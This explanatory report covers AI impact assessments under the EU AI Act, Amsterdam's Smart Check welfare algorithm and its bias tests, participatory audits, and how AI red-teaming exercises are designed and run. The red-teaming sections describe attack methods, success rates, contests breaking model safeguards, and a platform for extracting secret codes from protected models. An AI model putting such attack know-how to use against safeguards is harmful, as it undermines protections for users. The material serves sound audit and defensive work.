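The assessment has six required parts:

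1. how the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which categories of people the system is likely to affect;
4. which specific harms those people may suffer;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one done by the system's developer.

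Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult anyone. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations. The imaginary welfare office could therefore fill in all six parts without meeting a claimant, and might well leave out the rent again.

EU data-protection law goes slightly further. Organisations that plan risky uses of personal data must write a data protection impact assessment and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". In July 2026 the EU changed how this assessment fits together with the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer that has already met part of Article 27 through its data-protection assessment may refer to the relevant passages or copy them across,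 but its fundamental rights impact assessment must still cover everything else. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire for this purpose that allows such references.

Copying saves work, and the copied material could include the results of a consultation that the deployer held for the other assessment. But an assessment that focuses on personal data may miss harms with other causes. In the example, the 40-day wait came from the office's decision to withhold payment, and perfect data handling would not have shortened it.

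The amendments also postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that the package rolls back safeguards before they have taken effect. The main loss under Article 27 is time, because its list of required contents has not changed.

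If a type and model of system is on the market before the deadline, the new obligations don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. Under the original Act, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 at the latest.

### Where participation goes wrong

A panel of 12 can't represent a city. If 5% of claimants live in hostels and the office picks ten claimants at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them lives in a hostel. With 30 people, the chance is still 21%. Inviting a few hostel residents solves this, but the panel then can't show how common a problem is. An organisation can use a panel to discover what might go wrong, then use a survey or its own records to count how many people are affected. Panels also tend to attract confident people with free time, so it helps to recruit through organisations that others already trust.

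Paying participants only partly addresses the complaint that participation exploits them. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that an hourly fee may not reflect participants' effort, particularly when someone has to describe a painful experience to strangers. A company can also ask the same few community groups for help so often that they have no time for their own work. Sharing results between similar projects would reduce this burden, and so would asking people only about things the company is willing to change.

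Consultation often comes too late to affect the system. The institute describes a process in which a system's likely harms are carefully documented, but the developers carry on as before. The institute's own design has a related weakness, because applicants already have a project in mind when they apply. *Which Humans?* recommends that developers start with the problem people face and consider solutions that don't involve AI. For the welfare office, that might mean asking why so many applications contain mistakes. If the form is confusing, a better form could prevent more errors than the software catches.

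General-purpose models are harder to deal with because nobody can list the people they will affect. A company that releases one can't assemble everyone its customers will use it to score, advise or imitate. Assessing each use separately solves part of the problem. A welfare office that reads applications with a general-purpose model knows who its claimants are, and Article 27 places the duty to assess impacts on deployers like this one.

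That approach misses people who have no connection with any deployer. The victim of a fake intimate image may never have used the software that made it, and no one could have known to invite her to a workshop. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems designed to make such images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that can readily do so and lack adequate safeguards. A fixed rule is a better response than a panel when almost everyone agrees that a harm is serious.

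For less clear-cut harms, the developer of a general-purpose model can consult the groups that seem likely to suffer most and let anyone report a problem after release. Reporting lets people whom nobody thought to consult come forward, but only after the model has affected them.

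## What has changed when affected people took part

Consulting affected people can disappoint if they name only harms the developers had already listed, or if they name new ones and the project goes ahead unchanged. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, is relevant to both problems because the city tested the software for bias and also asked benefit recipients what they thought of it.

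### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the city's own figures.

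In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm to take over the first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to the investigators and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Officials expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. An algorithm for detecting child-care benefit fraud had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

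Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Data-protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse concedes that this required some trust, but its results largely agree with the city's internal reports.

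The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each piece of information affects a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee would check each flag before an investigation began, and a different employee would make the final decision.

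The training data were a weak point. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### The bias tests

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse calculated four common measures for the first version of the model:

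| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. An applicant who has done nothing wrong might care more about the fourth measure, where the gap was 70%. The gaps differ because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch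 ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

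The developers then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among people whose applications had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for everyone else. This weakened the statistical link between errors and any characteristics that go with a non-Western nationality. The gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups almost vanished.

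But men fared no better than before, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew, which the city missed because it had not looked at parents. The gap on the second measure in the table also widened, a common trade-off when groups differ in how often their applications contain errors. Still, the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers, and its accuracy was 20% higher in internal tests.

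### What the recipients objected to

Officials had first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections:

- Treating age, among other things, as a sign of fraud is discriminatory.
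- Processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities is disproportionate. The council put fraud at around 3% of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on people's data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and cut the number of variables but continued the project, and the council took no further part. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

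Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right that no version of Smart Check would have satisfied it, but benefit recipients beyond these 15 people in Amsterdam have reacted similarly. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions, even a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the technology.

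### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city says Smart Check began screening real applications in the spring of 2023, while Lighthouse says it began in June. Elected city councillors learned of the plan only in March, after the city had worked on it for years, which gives some weight to the complaint about democratic control.

Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* ("Legal protection against risk profiling"), takes the main figures from the city's final evaluation. The algorithm assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Applicants could opt out, but none did. Çapkurt is a legal scholar and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission.

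The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other people. Lighthouse convincingly attributes the large number of flags to the training data. Half the cases in it merited investigation, so the model's cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, and the developers could easily have raised it. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain.

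Sources disagree about how well the model did its main job of selecting applications to investigate. Lighthouse found that investigations increased but the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. Openresearch.amsterdam and Çapkurt both report, from the city's evaluation, that Smart Check selected applications better than the old method. Both findings call for caution because, if Lighthouse is right that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

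The pilot's figures also support the council's point about proportionality. If 3% of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, there were about 47 cases of fraud. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, about 88% of the people it flagged would not have been committing fraud, so the city would have had to check about eight people for each case. The 88% is not the model's error rate, because many of those people may have made honest mistakes that the city wanted to correct.

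Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, although the project team had wanted another 12 months. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate advising the city at its request, had recommended ending the pilot because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was needed. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". The city's official reason was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable.

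The process was still unfair after the city stopped Smart Check, because applications went back to caseworkers, who were known to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check had treated the same groups worse in the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Who found what

| Problem | Who raised it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
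| The first model wrongly flagged more people with a non-Western nationality | City's tests | Reweighted the data |
| The first model wrongly flagged more men | City's tests | Made no correction |
| Caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals | City's tests | Promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times |
| In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals | City's tests | Ended the project |
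| The model wrongly flagged more parents | Lighthouse's tests | Had not checked |
| The model used age as a risk factor | Recipients | Removed age |
| The search used too much personal data for what it would find | Recipients | Took more care to show that it used data responsibly |
| The project lacked transparency and democratic control | Recipients | Put the model in a public register and carried on |

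The recipients' objections hardly overlap with the test results. The city's tests measured how evenly wrongful flags fell on different groups, whereas the council asked whether the search was worth making at all, which comparing error rates could not answer. The council had feared discrimination, but the available accounts do not show that it foresaw which groups would fare worse, and only measurement revealed this. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says that the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too.

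This is good evidence that benefit recipients raise different problems from those that statistical tests find. It is weaker evidence that they raise different problems from experts, because De Zwart, who is not a recipient, also questioned whether the city needed Smart Check.

The order of events suggests that the recipients had a modest effect on the outcome. The council's advice changed which information went into the model, but its main request, to stop the project, had no visible effect for 20 months, until the city's own tests went badly. Openresearch.amsterdam gives the recipients more credit, describing a "crucial role" for citizen participation and linking the council's concerns to the end of the project. The council's opposition may have made a biased result harder to defend politically, but the alderman gave the result as his reason for stopping.

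A veto in March 2022 would have spared applicants the pilot and saved some of the money. It might also have kept the city from discovering its caseworkers' bias, though the city had done little with that finding by mid-2025. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the need for recipients to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of them.

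In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. It cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and said it would consult organisations representing recipients until a new one was ready (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its published explanation doesn't mention Smart Check.

### Audits by ordinary users

Nobody can rerun the Amsterdam project without the council and compare the results. Researchers have more control when they ask people to audit a system that anyone can use, such as an image generator.

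*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for auditing image generators, in which users compare the images that different prompts produce, look at other people's findings, write a structured report and discuss it. The researchers first watched 11 people, ten of whom had never used an image generator, look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion. One participant asked for pictures of an African man and his car, suspected a bias in the objects that the model associated with particular people, and tried the same prompt with different locations. Participants found more to comment on when they drew on places they had lived in or jobs they knew, but only one did so before the researchers suggested it. An organisation therefore can't assume that people recruited for their relevant experience will use it unless asked to.

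In the main study, 45 people used WeAudit over three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion. Deng and colleagues conclude that the system helped users notice harms that might otherwise go unseen and made their audits broader and deeper. Ten industry practitioners who looked at the users' reports found them useful for reducing harms and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work.

It is encouraging that users can write reports developers value. But the study does not show that users find problems experts miss, because the design Deng and colleagues describe had no team of experts auditing the same model for the same length of time. Practitioners could imagine using the reports, but this does not show that any product changed as a result.

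An example cited by Deng and colleagues has the same gap. People with disabilities who reviewed generated images noticed that the images tended to show disabled people in wheelchairs, sad and lonely. Other testers might well have missed this, but finding out would require showing them the same images.

More recent studies extend user auditing to new settings. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers designed auditing tools together with teachers in Hawai'i. The paper complains that much of the earlier work with young people only shows that teenagers can audit AI productively, and offers little help in designing tools for them. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), on search results, argues that companies can choose expert auditors who won't challenge them, whereas people from marginalised communities have reason to look for harms that technical benchmarks might miss. This is a good reason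 to expect different findings from users, but it isn't a measurement of the difference.

User auditing also has practical limits. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), no fixed group can cover everything people might ask a generative system, and inventing harmful requests burdens the people who do it. The researchers propose having an AI agent help at each stage, from exploring the system to writing the report, under explicit rules about what the agent may do and what the human decides. This would let a small group examine more of the system, but it could also steer people towards harms that AI developers already know about, which would defeat much of the purpose of involving users.

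### What companies do

Guidance on participation recommends that organisations involve the people with most to lose. All seven practitioners in Deng and colleagues' first round of interviews did something easier, using crowdsourcing platforms, which pay members of the public for online tasks, to find people outside their teams to test AI products. They wanted testers' life experience to cover their own blind spots, but several said their teams struggled to make use of it. One team had held a meeting about how to use it better.

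A crowdworker who tests a chatbot for an hour may never be affected by its decisions. The researchers also sought out practitioners who already involved users, so the typical company probably involves them less.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create, reuse or evaluate collections of prompts for red teaming language models. They found that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction and the users involved. For example, a list of single prompts in English will not reveal a problem that develops over a long conversation in another language. The paper also cites earlier research by Delgado and colleagues, who found that organisations tend to consult users and advocacy groups without giving them power over decisions. Interviews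 like these can explain why companies fall short of the guidance, but they cannot show how many do.

### Measuring participation

Five measures would make it easier to judge a participation exercise. The participants' verdict is the only one of the five that Deng and colleagues clearly set out to collect. The Amsterdam entries in the table are pieced together from public accounts.

| Measure | Evidence from Amsterdam and WeAudit |
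|---|---|
| New harms found per session | Amsterdam: three objections from three meetings, but it is unclear how many were new to the city. WeAudit: broader and deeper audits, by the researchers' assessment |
| Share of concerns answered | Amsterdam: one of three led to a change in the model |
| Decisions altered | Amsterdam: the choice of variables changed; the decision to hold a pilot did not |
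| Participants' own verdict | Amsterdam: the council wanted the project stopped. WeAudit: 45 users reflected on using the system |
| Harms predicted against harms that occurred | Amsterdam: the council feared discrimination, and the pilot found it |

Harms found by affected people are new only if they were missing from a list made beforehand. The best test would give experts and affected people the same system and the same amount of time, then compare their findings. Suppose experts find 20 harms and users find 15, with nine on both lists. The users have added six, for a total of 26. The overlap also helps give a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. Users found nine of the experts' 20 harms, or 45%. If they found 45% of all harms, there are about 33, and about seven remain undiscovered. This calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the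 two groups search independently. If users and experts tend to notice different kinds of harm, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

The share of concerns answered depends on what counts as an answer. Amsterdam responded to the council's second objection by taking more care to show that it used data responsibly, but this did not make the search any more proportionate. An organisation should therefore count replies and actual changes separately.

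To show that participation changed a decision, an organisation should write down what it plans to do before it consults anyone. Without that record, officials can credit participants with a change that was already planned or that happened for another reason. Participants' judgement is a useful check on such claims, but they may be pleased with how the organisation treated them even if it changed nothing.

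Comparing predictions with events is the hardest, because a warning that works prevents the harm it predicts. The council objected to the use of age, and the developers removed age from the model. If older and younger applicants then fared equally well, the council's objection may have prevented unfair treatment, or age may never have mattered. Some bias against one age group may also have remained. Lighthouse has published the model's results for people above and below the ages of 30, 40 and 50, so anyone can check how evenly wrongful flags were spread across age groups after the change.

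## How red teaming is run as part of an audit

Amsterdam's testers measured how Smart Check treated ordinary applications, and the Participation Council told the city its fears, but nobody had the job of making the system fail. Supporters of red teaming think somebody should have that job. The people who build and defend a system tend to miss the same faults because they share assumptions about how others will use it. An approaching launch date also gives them little reason to look harder, while a red team gets credit for every fault it finds.

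*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and red teaming later became common in commercial computer security. Most AI developers took it up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

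### An exercise step by step

Suppose the imaginary welfare office wants a chatbot to answer questions about income support. People can claim it if they have less than €10,000 in savings and are not studying full time.

The auditor starts by writing down a claim that is narrow enough to test, such as "The chatbot gives people correct advice about whether they can claim", because "The chatbot is safe" is too vague.

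The audit next needs a written definition of failure. Here, a conversation fails if the chatbot states or clearly implies the wrong answer, given what the user has told it. The definition must also settle borderline cases, such as a wrong answer followed by a warning that only a caseworker can decide. The practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues struggled with similar cases. Some models refused a request and then carried it out in the same reply, or gave a bad answer on one attempt but not on the next. The office could decide that a warning doesn't excuse a wrong answer, and require testers to repeat each failing conversation five times to see how often it fails.

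The plan then lists who might cause a failure and what access they have. This chatbot is most likely to mislead honest claimants who leave out a detail or write in a second language, although many red teams imagine a malicious attacker. Claimants have only the chat window. An employee who edits the web pages the chatbot draws on has more access, and could cause wrong advice by leaving an old savings limit online.

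The auditor recruits people who fit these roles, such as claimants, welfare advisers and a few people who are good at breaking software. The office's own staff can help, but they shouldn't be the whole team. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who test their own company's products may be unable to refuse the work or raise concerns in public.

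Time and pay affect what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. A bonus for every failure tempts testers to repeat the easiest one, so the office might pay by the hour and add a bonus for each new kind of failure.

The wording of the testers' instructions matters too. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them in 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five models. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Other differences between the five original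 texts may explain these results, and human testers may respond differently from an AI agent. Graders need a full definition of failure even if the testers get a short one. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the exact wording could help someone do harm.

During the exercise, testers record every conversation, the version of the software and what they were trying to do. They include the conversations in which the chatbot did well, because otherwise nobody could tell later what the team had covered.

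People who did not take part in the attack then grade the conversations, because a tester who has spent an hour trying to make the chatbot fail, perhaps for a bonus, will be inclined to see a failure. The office could ask caseworkers who know the rules to do this, without telling them who the testers were.

The auditor rates the severity of each failure by how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect and whether they would notice. The office repairs the worst faults first, and the testers try again. A few entries in the log might look like this:

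| Finding | Failure? | Severity | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time students learn that students can't claim | Yes, in all five repeats | High: they may never apply | Explain the rules for part-time and full-time students separately | Part-time students get the right answer, but some full-time students now hear that they can claim |
| Someone with €12,000 in savings learns that they can claim | Yes, in one of five repeats | Medium: a caseworker will catch the mistake, but only after a pointless application | Show the savings limit in every answer about savings | No failures in 50 conversations |
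| The chatbot sounds impatient | No, under the written definition | Not rated; the auditor tells the office | None required | None |

The first entry shows why Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to check that a repair hasn't introduced a new problem. The retest should include the original conversations, new ones on the same subject, and ordinary questions the chatbot used to answer correctly. If the testers only repeat the original conversations, the developers can pass the retest by correcting only those exact sentences.

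### Experts, the public and automated attackers

| Red team | What it is good at finding | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Mistakes that only a specialist would recognise, such as a misreading of benefits law | Expensive and slow; experts from one field share blind spots |
| Members of the public | Problems that arise in everyday life, including in other languages | Modest pay, but organisers must recruit, train and support many people |
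| Automated attackers | Failures that appear only after hundreds of small variations | Cheap per attempt; people must still decide what to look for and check the grading |

Outside experts help only if they know the subject being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model. According to Gillespie and colleagues, these experts came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", which deals with abuse of online services. Such a group could easily overlook bad advice about benefits. None of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

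Testing by the public can be cheap. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that many employers and others look down on. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice, and many drew on discrimination they had experienced. By their own judgment, 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Each participant received $38, which also covered surveys and an interview. This comes to about $9 per attempt, not counting the researchers' time.

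The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks uses data from a public platform where people try to extract secret codes from protected language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that runs the platform, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while users who worked only by hand solved 47.6%.

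Persistence probably explains some of this gap. The researchers initially classed any session with 10 or fewer attempts as manual, so people who gave up quickly pulled down the manual success rate. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged eight. The platform also suits automation unusually well, because a program can immediately check whether it has found the code, which is easier than checking whether a chatbot's answer is insulting.

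Manual and automated testing work better together, as Mulla and colleagues also suggest. A welfare adviser might notice that the benefits chatbot confuses part-time and full-time students. A program could then ask the question in hundreds of ways and grade the replies itself, because the correct answer for each invented student is known. A practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) wants experts from each field to supply the first test cases and principles for automated tools. Zhang and Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that automation should make human testers more proficient and leave them in control of their work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that automated attacks can also run continuously. The office could therefore repeat them whenever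 the chatbot or the rules change.

### STAR: assigned areas, matched graders and arbitration

Testers with complete freedom often concentrate on the same few faults. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind that was meant to prevent this. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's chatbots. For each conversation, a computer assembled different instructions, which included a rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also included a target group defined by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic.

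Two people who had not seen the conversation then graded it on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice. Medical professionals graded medical conversations, fact-checkers graded those about public affairs, and members of the target group usually graded those about hate speech or stereotypes. If the two grades were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another grade. The researchers kept all three grades.

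Assigning areas focused the STAR conversations as intended, and their most common themes were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine. Conversations from two exercises with looser instructions, one at Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacking conference, clustered around subjects such as malicious use and personal data. But the assigned areas did not reflect all the problems people meet. About 30% of a sample of conversations flagged by real users concerned advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the STAR sample.

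The evidence for matching graders to the target group is weaker. Members of the group said the chatbot broke the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For both rules combined, the figures are 45% and 39% in the paper's table, although the outsiders' figure is 30% in its text. Both kinds of grader rated only 17% of these conversations, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. Matching attackers to the target group made no significant difference. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts against their own group and 29% against others.

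Arbitration also revealed that many disagreements arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. If graders of the benefits chatbot disagree about whether "you may not be eligible" means "no", the auditor should clarify the definition of failure and have them grade those conversations again.

Later work suggests that using matched graders changes which problems are found but doesn't always raise the total. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), people inside and outside eight groups rated 6,822 short social media posts about those groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders called more of them toxic overall. Posts about Asian people were an exception, with outsiders more often missing harm that insiders saw. The study used posts rather than conversations with a chatbot,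 so its results may not fully apply to chatbots. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders also hides disagreements within a group.

More specific instructions do not always produce more failures. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad type of harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype and 17.3% when they named one particular harm. The main reason to assign areas is therefore to make sure somebody tests each one.

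For the benefits chatbot, the auditor could combine six kinds of claimant, four questions about eligibility and three styles of writing. Five conversations for each of the 72 combinations would make 360. Testing and grading took an average of 23 minutes per conversation in STAR, so 360 conversations would take about 140 hours of work at that rate. Caseworkers should grade whether the advice was correct, since the law determines the correct answer. Claimants are better placed to judge whether they would have understood it.

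### Testing the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues say that most AI red teams test the model and neglect everything around it. The benefits chatbot, for example, might answer every question correctly and still send people to an outdated form, or refer difficult cases to a phone line that nobody answers. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin when somebody first proposes a system, by asking whether AI is needed at all, and to continue until the organisation retires it.

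They also want red teams to consider effects that can't be seen in any single answer. For example, if the office closes its advice desk because the chatbot is popular, people who can't use the chatbot will lose their only source of help. Caseworkers who rely on the chatbot may gradually forget the rules and stop noticing its mistakes.

This wider scope makes results harder to judge. A grader can decide in minutes whether a piece of advice was wrong, but a decline in caseworkers' knowledge takes months to measure and could have other causes. Majumdar and colleagues recommend combining red teaming with other kinds of testing, and acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. An auditor can make part of this easier by writing a separate claim about the whole service, such as "anyone who gets wrong advice can have it corrected within a week". Testers could check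 this by taking a wrong answer to the phone line and seeing whether it is corrected in that time.

Even tests of the model alone are often narrower than real use. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly academics, and 19 of them studied only single messages. Many reused existing collections of prompts and accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. A model's answers can also vary by language. One interviewee asked a model whether prolonged phone use would damage their eyesight. It gave a harsh warning in English but told them not to worry in Chinese. An office whose claimants speak several languages should test the chatbot in all of them.

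### The people who do the work

Gillespie and colleagues describe red teaming as a social practice as well as a technical one, because someone has to decide, based on their values, what counts as harm, and someone has to read the results. They compare it with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Platforms that first relied on their own employees' judgement often underestimated the harm to women and minorities, and the public long overlooked what the work did to moderators. AI companies also use contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers, who generally have less job security than employees. Gillespie and colleagues base this argument on experience with related work, not on a study of red teams.

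In the South Korean study, participants reported much more distress after 45 minutes of provoking insults about people like themselves, and they felt that others valued their group less. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a sense of shame. Participants' individual self-esteem did not change significantly, and some felt empowered because they were protecting others. Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk of serious distress, so an exercise without such screening might do more harm. They had no comparison group, and they took measurements only just before and after the task, so they couldn't tell how long the effects lasted.

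These results create a dilemma for auditors, because the people who know most about a harm may also be the most distressed by testing for it. The researchers warned applicants about the content, let participants stop at any time with full pay, and arranged access to counselling. Claimants who test a benefits chatbot deserve similar care, since a wrong refusal may remind them of a time they were actually refused benefits.

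### Red teaming a plan

A red team can also attack the reasons for buying a system. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes that boards of directors commission this before they approve a major AI project. The team examines six things:

- whether the project serves the organisation's purpose;
- which assumptions the plan relies on;
- what would happen if a supplier failed;
- whether the finances could survive higher costs or smaller benefits;
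- whether the organisation is ready to meet its legal duties;
- who could explain, override and correct the system's decisions.

The team then grades the evidence for each assumption. For the benefits chatbot, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | Assumption in the office's plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | 40% of phone calls are about eligibility | Last year's call records |
| Tested | Claimants can understand the answers | A trial with 60 claimants |
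| Inferred | People will use the chatbot instead of phoning | Experience in a neighbouring city |
| Asserted | The chatbot will save €200,000 a year | None beyond the supplier's brochure |
| Contradicted | The supplier will keep the same model for five years | The contract lets it switch models with 30 days' notice |
| Unknown | The chatbot is as accurate as the phone line | Nobody has checked the phone line |

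This resembles the register of assumptions that an auditor might compile, but Janssen adds rules to stop the plan's supporters from controlling the result. An independent committee of the board commissions the work. Managers may correct factual errors but can't soften the findings, and the team reports any refusal of access. Team members must have no financial interest in the project going ahead. The board then records its decision and any assumptions that still lack good evidence.

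Janssen presents the method as a design that still needs empirical testing, and recommends it only for major commitments because it takes a lot of work. The proposed trials include giving some boards the red team's findings and others only the plan, having several reviewers grade the same assumptions, and applying the method to a live decision. Janssen also wants to compare it with existing methods such as the pre-mortem, a meeting in which people imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. This comparison matters because a pre-mortem can be done in an afternoon. Janssen also suggests applying the method to projects that have already failed, but this would be less convincing because the reviewers may already know which assumption was wrong.

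## What a red-team result shows

Red teams report which failures they found and, usually, how often their attacks worked. An organisation deciding whether to release a system also wants to know how often it will fail once ordinary people use it, but a red team's figures are a poor guide to that.

### One failure and a thousand clean attempts

If the benefits chatbot tells a part-time student that students can't claim, and does so again when the tester repeats the conversation, the office knows that the chatbot can make this mistake. Correct answers to other claimants, however many, don't change that. The office still doesn't know how many claimants will get the wrong answer, but it has good reason to fix the problem.

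A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a testing company's public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, includes the results of a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models. They sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, but 3,329 of the participants (74%) never succeeded and could truthfully have reported finding no failures.

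A clean result means more if the team was skilled, had enough time and access, and tried the kinds of attack the system will face. An auditor can check the team's skill by planting faults and counting how many the team finds.

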